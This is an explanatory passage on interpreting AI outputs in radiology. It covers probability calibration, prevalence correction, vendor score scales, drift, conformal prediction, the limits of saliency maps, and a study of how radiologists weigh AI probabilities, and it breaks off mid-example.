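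Even a test at one hospital can make a model's probabilities look more reliable than they are. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) compared two ways of dividing the same brain scans into training and test sets. One network's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0034 when slices from the same patient could appear in both sets, but 0.0321, nearly ten times as high, when each patient's slices were kept in one set.

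### Correcting for a different prevalence

A model's probabilities reflect how common each class was where developers built it. Humpherys and Jones return to their BI-RADS example, in which the model reports (0.70, 0.30) for categories 3 and 4A. Suppose these categories occurred in a ratio of 90 to 10 at the development site but occur 60 to 40 at a new clinic. The correction is easiest with odds, here the odds of category 3 against category 4A:

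1. The starting odds at the development site were 90/10 = 9.
2. The model's output has odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33.
3. Dividing the second figure by the first isolates what the image contributed: 2.33/9 = 0.259. An image like this is about 3.9 times as common in category 4A as in category 3.
4. The starting odds at the new clinic are 60/40 = 1.5, so the corrected odds are 1.5 × 0.259 = 0.389.
5. Converting back to a probability gives 0.389/1.389 = 0.28 for category 3, and therefore 0.72 for category 4A.

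With cancer risks of 1% and 6% in the two categories, the propagated risk is (0.28 × 0.01) + (0.72 × 0.06) = 4.6%, up from 2.5%. The top label also changes from "probably benign" to "low suspicion", although the image and the model are the same.

Temperature scaling cannot make this correction. A change in prevalence adds a constant to the log-odds, here −1.79, which turns 0.85 into −0.94. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number, so it cannot change their sign. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues confirmed this on 30 medical image tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023). They trained and calibrated models, then changed the mix of classes in the test images until one class was up to ten times as common as another. Temperature scaling alone left the models miscalibrated. Adding a constant for each class, and weighting the calibration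 cases to match the new prevalence, kept the calibration error near zero. This needed only an estimate of the new prevalence, not newly labelled images. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

The correction assumes that images in a given class look the same at one site as at the other. That is reasonable when a disease determines what appears in the image, but less safe for BI-RADS categories, which radiologists assign by looking at the image. If the new clinic has more 4A findings only because its radiologists are quicker to use that category, its 4A images will look different from the original site's, and the corrected probabilities will be wrong.

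### Scores that resemble probabilities

Many commercial products display a number that is not a probability of disease. Transpara, a program for mammograms, gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, Transpara's maker set the scale so that about 10% of examinations receive each score. A score of 10 therefore means the examination is among the most suspicious tenth.

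Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of the program on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Of the 12,605 that scored 10 with the newer version, 5.5% had a cancer found at screening. Including cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, the rate was 6.2% for a score of 10, 0.5% for a score of 9 and 0.07% for a score of 5. The risk at 10 was thus about 13 times as high as at 9, which a radiologist could not infer from the scores alone.

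Scales from 0 to 100 are even easier to misread, because a score with a percent sign can look like a probability of cancer even when it isn't one. Lunit's mammography software shows a score from 0 to 100% for each breast, according to *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*.

The same score can also mean different things on different machines. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) examined ProFound AI, which scores mammograms from 0 to 100, on 22,673 Swiss examinations. The median score was 10 on Siemens devices, 8 on GE devices and 3 on Philips devices. Among women with cancers found at screening, the medians were 75, 74 and 28. A single threshold of 23 would have missed 16 of those 115 cancers, 12 of them on the Philips device. Separate thresholds reduced the misses only to 14, which suggests that the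 software also ranked the Philips images less well, a problem that adjusting the scale cannot fix.

### How certain the probability is

A probability of 35% can come from a model trained on thousands of similar X-rays or from one trained on none. Suppose five separately trained models report probabilities of 33%, 34%, 35%, 36% and 37% for one X-ray, and 5%, 10%, 30%, 55% and 75% for another. The average is 35% in both cases, but the probability reported for the second X-ray depends heavily on which model the hospital uses.

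A set of models compared in this way is called a deep ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout does something similar with one model, by running the same image many times with a different random part of the network switched off each time. According to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), both mainly measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limits in what the model has learned. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself, for example when it is too blurred to settle the question, and more training data would not remove it.

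Five models trained on the same mislabelled images can all give nearly the same wrong probability, so a narrow spread does not prove that the probability is right.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of classes instead of a number. It needs labelled cases that the model was not trained on. Suppose there are 99 of them and the hospital wants sets that contain the correct class 90% of the time. For each case, the software calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so a larger value means a worse prediction. It ranks the 99 values from smallest to largest and takes the 90th, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. If that value is 0.75, every future set will include all classes to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.25.

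An examination with (0.70, 0.30) then gets the set "3 or 4A", while one with (0.90, 0.10) gets only "3". The method guarantees that at least 90% of sets will contain the correct class, averaged over patients and over possible collections of calibration cases. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce large sets. The guarantee requires only that new patients and calibration cases be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A change in prevalence or scanner violates this requirement.

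The guarantee does not cover each patient or each disease. In the department where 5% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, the sets could omit the correct answer for all of those patients and still include it for 90% of patients overall, if they included it for about 95% of the others. Choosing a separate cutoff for each class fixes this but needs enough calibration cases with the rare disease. The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets that name only one class, which radiologists would be most likely to rely on. A set also lacks the probabilities needed to calculate the risk of an outcome, so "3 or 4A" narrows the cancer risk in the example only to between 1% and 6%.

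### When experts disagree about the labels

Calibration is relative to a reference standard. Suppose 30% of qualified radiologists would put a finding in category 4A and the rest would put it in category 3. If each training label came from one radiologist, a calibrated model should report 30% for 4A. If each label came from a majority vote of three radiologists judging independently, it should report about 22%, the chance that at least two of the three would choose 4A. Each figure is correct for its reference standard, but neither is the probability of cancer.

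Wrong labels also undermine temperature scaling. Suppose a model is right about 95% of cases, but one in five of the yes-or-no labels used to fit the temperature is wrong, at random. The model will appear to be right only 77% of the time, and temperature scaling will lower its confidence to match. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) tested this on medical images with 20% of the labels wrong, and found that ordinary temperature scaling failed and could make calibration worse. A modified method that allowed for the errors came close to the results with clean labels.

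### Differences between groups of patients

A probability that is right on average can still be wrong for a recognizable group. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, followed 24,427 women screened with Transpara at an American hospital. Among women whose examinations Transpara rated "elevated", 13.6% of those without earlier breast procedures had cancer, compared with 5.5% of those who had had breast surgery and 4.9% of those with a metal clip from an earlier biopsy.

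Cancer was about equally common in all three groups, at roughly 8 per 1,000, so the prevalence correction would not remove the difference. The software placed women with earlier procedures in the category twice as often as other women, perhaps because scars and clips can resemble disease. Pooling everyone gives 10.6%, which is too low for the largest group and about twice the observed rate for the other two. Those two rates are based on only 17 cancers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

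Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, checked the calibration of Google's mammography system on 115,973 British women. They found no concerning differences in calibration between groups at the thresholds they used, though the scores were somewhat too high for Asian women and for women in their fifties.

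### Drift after deployment

Kelly and colleagues also ran the system at two London screening services in 2023, without letting it affect care. They had chosen its thresholds using mammograms from 2016. Within about two weeks it was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so the system still ranked the mammograms well, but its scores had shifted.

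A change of equipment can have the same effect. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a British programme in which the vendor's threshold led to a recall rate of 48.3%. Local adjustment lowered the rate to 13.0%, but it roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. Updates to the AI itself can be less disruptive. In Larsen and colleagues' comparison, the newer version of Transpara scored more of the cancers 10, while the share of 10s that were cancers stayed almost the same.

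Vendors can adjust a threshold with local data. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports that one vendor did this with 10,000 cases from each centre. Adjusting the threshold restores a sensible recall rate, which is enough if the radiologist sees only a label. If the software displays a probability, the whole scale needs correcting, which requires knowing which patients had the disease.

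Screening programmes need a long time to check whether reported probabilities match actual cancer rates. Kelly and colleagues' 9,266 London examinations included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to check a range of probabilities. Cancers missed at screening may not appear until the next round, which in Britain is three years later. A rise in the recall rate is visible within weeks, but it doesn't show whether the scores have drifted or more women have cancer.

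## What a saliency map shows and what it leaves out

Even a perfectly calibrated probability does not show which part of the image produced it. A saliency map adds a location. In the example of the X-ray with a 35% score, the map shows a patch of colour over the top of the left lung. The calculation behind the patch supports a weaker conclusion than "the model found a pneumothorax here", which is what the patch seems to mean.

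### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Grad-CAM is one of the most common saliency methods in radiology, although Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed it on everyday photographs. It uses the network's last convolutional layer, which still retains information about where things are in the image. This layer produces many small grids of numbers, called feature maps, each of which responds to a different pattern.

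Let A^k_ij be the value of feature map k in row i and column j, N the number of cells in each grid, and z the value the network computes for the finding before the sigmoid. Grad-CAM then has three steps:

1. Calculate the gradient ∂z/∂A^k_ij for every cell, which is the rate at which z would rise if that cell's value rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients over each grid to get one weight per feature map: α_k = (1/N) × Σ_ij ∂z/∂A^k_ij.
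3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero: L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij).

The software stretches the resulting grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with four cells. Map 1 responds to a sharp line like the edge of a collapsed lung, and map 2 responds to normal lung markings. The network averages each map, multiplies the first average by 1.5 and the second by −0.5, and adds both results to a constant of −1.12.

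| Part of the image | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted total | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 1 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 1 | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −0.375 | 0 |

The averages are 1 and 2, so z = (1.5 × 1) − (0.5 × 2) − 1.12 = −0.62, which gives the same score of 0.35 as before. Raising one cell by 1 raises its map's average by a quarter, so the gradients, and therefore the weights, are 1.5/4 = 0.375 and −0.5/4 = −0.125. Only the top right is coloured, which on a chest X-ray is the top of the patient's left lung.

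The four weighted totals add up to 0.5, which is exactly z minus its constant. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out this identity in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* It holds for any network that ends, like this one, by averaging its feature maps and taking a weighted sum. Before its negative values are removed, such a map shows how much each part of the image adds to or subtracts from the score. A radiologist who sees a high score and a convincing patch is therefore seeing the same evidence twice.

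The map also leaves out the constant and any negative values. If the constant were 1.88 instead of −1.12, the score would be 92%, but the map would be identical. The bottom half of the image counted against a pneumothorax, but on the map it looks the same as a region that had no influence. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because maps that kept them sometimes highlighted more than the class in question.

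Low resolution also limits what a saliency map can show. The grids in Selvaraju and colleagues' networks had 14 by 14 cells. One of the chest X-ray networks that Chapagai and colleagues tested had a 10 by 10 grid, so each cell covered a hundredth of the image. The smooth edges of a coloured patch come from stretching the grid to fit the image and do not trace the edges of anything in the patient.

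### Integrated gradients, occlusion and trained boxes

Integrated gradients assign a value to every pixel. The method starts from a baseline image, such as a black one, and fades the X-ray in gradually. A pixel with value x in the X-ray and x̄ in the baseline receives:

(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ (∂z/∂x) dt

where the gradient comes from the image that is a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the X-ray. The pixel values add up to the difference between the model's output for the X-ray and its output for the baseline.

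Occlusion needs no gradients. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) describes software that slides a window over the image, hides what is underneath, and averages the changes in the output. If hiding the top of the left lung cut the probability from 35% to 10%, that area would get a value of 25 points. This is the most direct of the three methods, but the model has to run again for every window position, and a lung with a grey square in the middle is unlike anything in its training data.

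A box or outline from a model trained to locate lesions differs from a saliency map, even if the two look similar on the screen. That model learns from lesions that people have marked, so its box is a prediction about location, and radiologists can check it against their own outlines. The classifier behind a saliency map usually learns only whether a finding is somewhere in the image. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) notes that nobody knows what the correct map would be, so a saliency map has no comparable reference standard. A radiologist's outline can't fill that role, because it shows where the disease is and the classifier may have used something else.

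### What the patch can support

The patch in the example indicates that the model's output was sensitive to what the network computed in that part of the image. It does not identify which property of the region mattered, so it cannot show why the model favoured pneumothorax. It also cannot show whether the model was right.

Suppose a model diagnoses a pneumothorax from a dark area at the top of the lung, but the area is a bulla, an air-filled space inside the lung that can look similar. The saliency map would highlight the place a radiologist would look and correctly show where the model found its evidence, even though the diagnosis was wrong. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, warns that a map can highlight the correct area when the prediction is wrong, and that the maps for several classes can be the same. If the maps for pneumothorax and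 bulla both covered the top of the lung, neither would explain why the model scored one higher.

Some findings are defined partly by what is missing. In a pneumothorax, the normal lung markings stop before the chest wall, leaving a dark space beyond them. Integrated gradients with a black baseline scales each pixel's attribution by how far the pixel is from black, so the darkest pixels get almost none, however much the model relied on them. Grad-CAM can highlight the area if one of the model's feature maps responds to missing markings, but the highlight looks the same whether the model responded to something present or something absent.

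Negative results are even harder to explain with a saliency map, because ruling out a pneumothorax means checking the whole edge of the lung, and no single highlighted patch can show that this was done. The pulmonary embolism software described earlier avoids the issue by showing a heat map only when it detects a clot, so radiologists get no map for the clots it misses.

An enlarged heart is also hard to explain with a saliency map, because the diagnosis depends on the heart's size relative to the chest, and a patch over the heart shows neither measurement. One of Chapagai and colleagues' networks still placed the peak of its map inside the radiologist's box for 96% of the enlarged hearts from the hospital where it was trained. But the heart is large and in nearly the same place in everyone, so a map that always peaked there would also do well.

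Saliency maps can fail when disease is diffuse. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025) describes a chest CT model whose developers used Grad-CAM for lung cancer. They also considered it for calcium in the heart's arteries and for bronchiectasis, a widening of the airways, but found the early maps ambiguous.

### Does the map depend on the model?

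*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* distinguishes plausible saliency maps from faithful ones. A plausible map matches what a clinician expects to see, and a faithful map reflects the computation the model performed. A faithful map can be implausible if the model relies on a scanner artefact. A plausible but unfaithful map is more dangerous because it looks just like a good one. The review cites a survey of 490 radiology studies published up to January 2021, of which 179 included some form of explanation but only one formally measured its quality.

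In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of faithfulness. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, working back from the last layer to the first, and made a new map at each stage. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change as the weights are replaced. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave the same picture throughout, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

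Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird in one photograph was still visible in the map after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. It could only guess on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit. They compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines without a trained model.

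*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the results of the weight test depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. A failure on ordinary photographs may therefore be due to the photographs as well as the method. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model, not that the map is a good account of it. Grad-CAM passed again when Chapagai and colleagues scrambled the weights of chest X-ray networks, but it did poorly on their other tests.

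### Does the map find the disease?

In October 2022 a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta published a study comparing saliency maps with radiologists. Harvard Medical School reported that it covered seven saliency methods and ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose on X-rays. Two radiologists outlined the findings on a test set of 668 chest X-rays, and three others independently marked the same findings to provide a human benchmark. One measure was the hit rate, the share of findings for which the map's strongest point, or the point the radiologist chose, fell inside the reference outline.

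Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven saliency methods, but its hit rate averaged 29% below the radiologists'. For lung lesions it was 66% below. The model recognized tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.97, but the peak of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The maps were worst for small and irregularly shaped findings. They did better when scored by overlapping area, with higher scores than the radiologists' for two of the ten findings.

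A miss is hard to interpret because the map may have misrepresented a model that was using the right region, or it may have correctly shown that the model was using the wrong one. The hit rate counts both cases as misses, even though the map worked in the second.

Later tests have found similar gaps. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a mammography study with hit rates of 0.41 for Grad-CAM and 0.30 and 0.35 for two of its variants. Chapagai and colleagues tested two networks of their own using the outlines and radiologists' marks from the 2022 benchmark. On 520 findings, the radiologists' hit rate was 0.888. Grad-CAM's was 0.575 for a convolutional network and 0.381 for a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another.

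Part of the transformer's poor result may come from using Grad-CAM, which was designed for other networks. *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey, cites a study that compared Grad-CAM with maps built from a transformer's attention values, which determine how strongly it relates each image patch to the others. The attention maps reproduced pneumothorax regions better, and physicians rated them higher.

### Can the map expose a wrong answer?

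When reading a new patient's X-ray, a radiologist has no reference outline to compare the map with. The map would be most useful then if it looked different when the model was wrong, and Chapagai and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained both networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then ran them on new X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, which gave 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the positive calls were wrong, depending on the network and hospital, so the test included many errors.

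One way to measure a saliency map is to divide the share of its colour that falls on the chest by the chest's share of the image. A ratio of 1 means the colour is spread evenly. For the convolutional network, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both correct and wrong calls.

They then used the AUC to measure how well this number separated correct positive calls from wrong ones. At the NIH, the AUC was 0.484 for the convolutional network. The distance between the model's score and its threshold, which requires no map, had an AUC of 0.646. Adding the map to a detector that already used the score improved the AUC by no more than 0.011 at any hospital.

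The map carried some information in Hanoi, with an AUC of 0.618, but this made matters worse because the detector had learned the opposite pattern at the NIH. There, maps concentrated on the chest accompanied slightly more errors once the researchers allowed for the model's confidence, whereas in Hanoi they accompanied more correct calls. Keeping only the half of Hanoi's positive calls with scores furthest above the threshold cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50%.

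When the convolutional network missed a finding, its saliency map tended to be more concentrated than when it correctly called the finding absent. In the missed cases, the evidence was strong but fell just short of the threshold. Displaying the probability would show this more simply.

The measure is crude because it scores colour on a healthy part of the lung as highly as colour on a lesion. A radiologist might notice finer differences, but a more exact measure of location would be hard to apply to the errors that matter here, since a false positive has no lesion to compare the patch with. Two other methods gave the same overall result, including LIME, which hides different parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in output.

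### Newer models and better-looking maps

Vision-language models answer written questions about an image, and developers often show their attention values as heat maps. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared these maps with the effect of hiding each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn. For three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, patches with more attention tended to matter slightly less to the answer, with rank correlations between −0.05 and −0.17. On another collection of X-rays, the correlations were about +0.06. A radiologist could use the map as a guide to what drove the answer only if the correlation were strongly positive.

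A model called LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when the X-ray was removed, so its heat maps accompanied answers that hardly depended on the image.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that none of the vision-language models' maps had more than 22% of its weight inside a radiologist's outline. A conventional chest X-ray classifier included as a control reached only 21%, so this result does not distinguish the new models from older ones. The experiments with hidden patches are stronger evidence against the maps.

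These models can also write out reasons for their answers. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cautions that such text may describe plausible reasoning that had no part in producing the prediction.

Developers can train a model so that its maps fit the disease more closely, but a closer fit may not make them more faithful. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) examines this with MRI scans of brain tumours. One test reveals the image piece by piece, starting with the regions the map ranks highest, and measures how fast the model's confidence rises. After this training, the score improved from 0.73 to 0.78. In a second test, which removes the top-ranked regions first, the score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third measure stayed at 0.57.

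Such disagreements make it hard to name a best method. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared methods on a transformer for breast MRI and found that their ranking depended strongly on how the test was set up. A vendor could therefore choose a test that its maps pass.

### The false-reassurance argument

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known case against relying on these methods in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Chapagai and colleagues summarize the paper as arguing that explanations added after a prediction cannot provide assurance about an individual patient and give false reassurance. Boris Babic and colleagues made a similar argument the same year. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that they called the result "ersatz understanding", a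 false impression of knowing how the model works.

The objection fits what Grad-CAM computes. A radiologist with one patient wants to know whether to believe the 35%, but the patch shows only a location. To treat that location as a reason, the radiologist has to assume that the model reacted to the same feature a radiologist would have noticed there, which is what needed checking. Radiologists are most tempted to assume this when the patch covers something suspicious, but the patch is also likely to cover something suspicious in a false alarm.

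Defenders of explanations acknowledge that they can fail. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) lists seven criticisms, including that explanations are unreliable and that they may work in aggregate but not for individuals. On unreliability, it replies that users can manage the faults if they know about them and how to counter them. This is harder for a radiologist with a queue of scans than for a developer who has time to run tests.

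A more modest argument for saliency maps is that they can direct attention to a small abnormality, which the radiologist can then judge without knowing why the model reacted to it. A wrong highlight wastes only a few seconds, provided the radiologist still checks the rest of the image. However, maps are worst at locating small findings, where this help would be most useful. A model trained to locate lesions is better suited to the job if there are enough images with outlined lesions to train it. Experiments with radiologists are needed to find out whether either kind of mark improves their decisions.

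Saliency maps are most useful for auditing a model before or after a hospital adopts it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that heat maps highlight surgical staples, skin markings and pen annotations, and that clinicians may mistake these highlights for insight into the disease. The same highlights are useful to an auditor because they can reveal that a model relies on features unrelated to the disease. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that saliency maps helped show that many models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays used features outside the lungs. One was the marker for a portable X-ray machine, which staff tend to use for sicker patients.

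Unreliable maps are also less of a problem in an audit than in a single diagnosis. The auditor can look through hundreds of them, notice that many highlight the same marker, then hide the marker and measure whether the model's scores fall. If they do, the conclusion that the model relies on the marker no longer depends on the maps.

Such an audit will miss some shortcuts. The pneumothorax model that Hillis and colleagues tested may have relied on chest drains, which often lie close to the edge of the collapsed lung. On a 10-by-10 grid, the drain and the edge can fall in the same cell, so the patch would look right whichever one the model used. Other shortcuts may have no particular location. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* describes a pneumonia model trained on X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of the disease. The model learned to recognize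 the hospital system and used it to predict pneumonia. If it recognized the system from the general brightness or texture of the image, a map would have no one place to highlight.

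## How radiologists combine a displayed probability with their own reading

A radiologist who sees "pneumothorax: 35%" also has the X-ray and usually a note on why the patient came to hospital. To use the number well, the radiologist has to judge how strongly it counts for or against a pneumothorax, and how much of that evidence their own opinion already takes into account. When researchers tested these two judgements, radiologists made large errors in both.

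### Estimating a probability without the image

Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, tested how radiologists judge CAD output without seeing the mammogram. At two radiology conferences, in 2018 and 2019, they asked 28 radiologists to imagine a mammogram that CAD software had called positive or negative for cancer. The radiologists saw the software's verdict, the share of cancers it caught, the share of healthy women it flagged, and how common breast cancer was among the patients, but no probability from the software. They then used a slider to estimate the probability that the woman had cancer.

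Suppose 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, and the software catches 95% of cancers but also flags 5% of healthy women. Among 100,000 women, it would flag 475 with cancer and 4,975 without, so a woman it flags has about a 9% chance of having cancer.

The radiologists' estimates were 30 percentage points too high on average, and they varied widely. In some problems, the software never missed a cancer and had called the mammogram negative, so the correct answer was zero, but the radiologists still gave higher estimates. The prevalence had no statistically significant effect on their answers, although raising it from 0.5% to 5% in the example above raises the correct answer from 9% to 50%.

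Branch and colleagues gave the same problems to 25 volunteers from outside the profession, who overestimated by 37 points. The volunteers also decided whether to recall each imaginary patient for more tests. They recalled 83% of the women whose mammograms the software had classified as positive and 38% of those it had classified as negative, including many who could not have had cancer.

The task was artificial. Only three of the radiologists specialized in mammography, each had only a few minutes, and some of the hypothetical software flagged 95% of healthy women. Still, a radiologist who sees only a label must somehow do this calculation to get a probability. Software that displays a calibrated probability has already done it, leaving the radiologist to combine that probability with what the image shows.

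### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how 227 professional radiologists used AI predictions when reading the chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. Most of the radiologists were recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. A radiologist read each case under one of four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with AI predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

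The predictions came from a model that uses only the image and was trained on 224,316 X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. Radiologists in the AI conditions saw its probability for each of a list of findings, with no label or saliency map. Before starting, they read about the model's accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly, including one about what an 80% prediction means.

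For each finding, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present. Unless they had practically ruled the finding out, they also stated whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The slider let the researchers detect a shift from 30% to 45%, which a yes-or-no answer would have hidden.

The main analysis covers two broad findings. Airspace opacity is a pale area where something other than air fills part of the lung, and cardiomediastinal abnormality is an abnormal appearance of the heart or the centre of the chest. To set the reference standard, five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York saw both the X-ray and the history and gave a probability for every finding. Agarwal and colleagues counted a finding as present if the average of the five probabilities exceeded 50%, which happened in about 15% of cases.

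Radiologists differ a great deal in skill, so comparing one group that had AI with another that did not would have required a very large number of them. The researchers instead compared each radiologist's readings with and without AI, using three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | What each one read | What the design compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 cases, 15 under each condition, none of them twice | The same radiologist on different cases |
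| 2 | 33 | 60 cases, each under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | The same radiologist on the same case |
| 3 | 35 | 50 cases, each without AI and then again with it | The same radiologist on the same case, always with AI second |

Design 2 depends on radiologists not remembering predictions from earlier sessions. They apparently did not remember them, since their answers moved towards the AI's only when its prediction was on the screen. In Design 3, the effect of AI is mixed with the effect of a second look. The main results were similar in all three designs.

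The participants also seem to have taken the work seriously. They agreed with the Mount Sinai panel about as often as the radiologists who originally reported the same X-rays did. A randomly chosen group could win a $120 bonus for accuracy, and this made no detectable difference to their answers.

### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

For the two findings together, the model had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the model's probability with the radiologist's own reached 0.88, so each contributed information that the other lacked. For pneumothorax, however, the model outperformed only 43% of the radiologists.

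Without AI, the radiologists' probabilities differed from the model's by about 21 percentage points on average. Seeing the model's probability reduced this gap by 18.3%, or about 4 points.

Seeing AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, which counts as 100% if the finding is present and 0% if it is absent. With the X-ray alone, the average distance was 22.6 points. Adding AI predictions increased it by 0.3 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. The margin of error also rules out an average improvement of much more than half a point. Readings with AI took about 4% longer.

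Clinical history did help, reducing the distance by 0.9 points, or 4%. For example, an opacity on an X-ray can be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is the likely cause if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if not. The model did not have this information, which is one reason to keep a radiologist involved.

The average effect of AI was close to zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. When the model gave a probability below 20%, radiologists who saw it came closer to the panel's verdict. When the probability was in the middle of the scale, such as 35%, those who saw it ended up further from the verdict and made more wrong recommendations about follow-up. There were too few cases above 80% to draw a conclusion.

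Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by the probability that the radiologist had given without AI. In this comparison, AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that the finding was absent. This evidence is weaker because a radiologist's answers vary between readings of the same X-ray. A radiologist who answers 50% the first time will often give a more decisive answer the next time, with or without AI, and one who answers 0% can only repeat that answer or give a higher one. Sorting by the model's probability avoids this problem because the model always gives the same output for the same X-ray.

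Seeing a probability could not make radiologists who reasoned perfectly less accurate on average, because they could always ignore it. The losses in the middle of the scale must therefore come from how the radiologists used the probability.

### A model of the combination

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the radiologists' answers. It uses log-odds, the scale on which independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

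log-odds after seeing the AI = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log-odds before seeing it

The likelihood ratio is the frequency of the AI's output among X-rays with the finding, divided by its frequency among X-rays without it. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the finding, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. The weight b describes how much the radiologist uses the AI's evidence, and d describes how much they use their own. If both weights are 1 and the likelihood ratio is the right one, the equation is Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability. The economist David Grether introduced weights of this kind in 1980 to describe how people depart from that rule.

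Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect as when radiologists give the AI's evidence less weight (b) than their own (d), and automation bias as when they give it more.

A radiologist with perfect weights can still err by using the wrong likelihood ratio. The model and the radiologist look at the same image. If a pale patch at the base of the lung has raised both the radiologist's estimate and the model's score, adding the two counts the patch twice. The right ratio measures only what the AI's output adds for a radiologist who has already seen the patch. Signal dependence neglect means using the ratio for X-rays in general, as if the AI had examined something the radiologist had not.

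Estimating the weights requires knowing what each radiologist thought before seeing the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues used 11,420 assessments from Designs 2 and 3, in which the same radiologist had judged the same case with and without the AI's output. A single unaided answer is a noisy measure of a radiologist's opinion, so they corrected for the noise using other radiologists' readings of the case. To get the likelihood ratios, they trained a separate machine-learning model to estimate how often the panel found the condition, given the AI's output and the radiologist's unaided answers.

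They then compared three versions of the equation. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own fit the data best, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Its test statistic, which is lower when the fit is better, was 3.25, compared with 32.22 and 29.27 for the two versions in which radiologists allow for the overlap.

According to the best-fitting version, radiologists shifted their estimates on the log-odds scale by about a quarter of what the AI's output would justify if it were entirely new to them, whether or not it was new.

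### The same answer to four different problems

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance of an opacity. The AI then gives an output that is eight times as common among X-rays with an opacity as among those without one.

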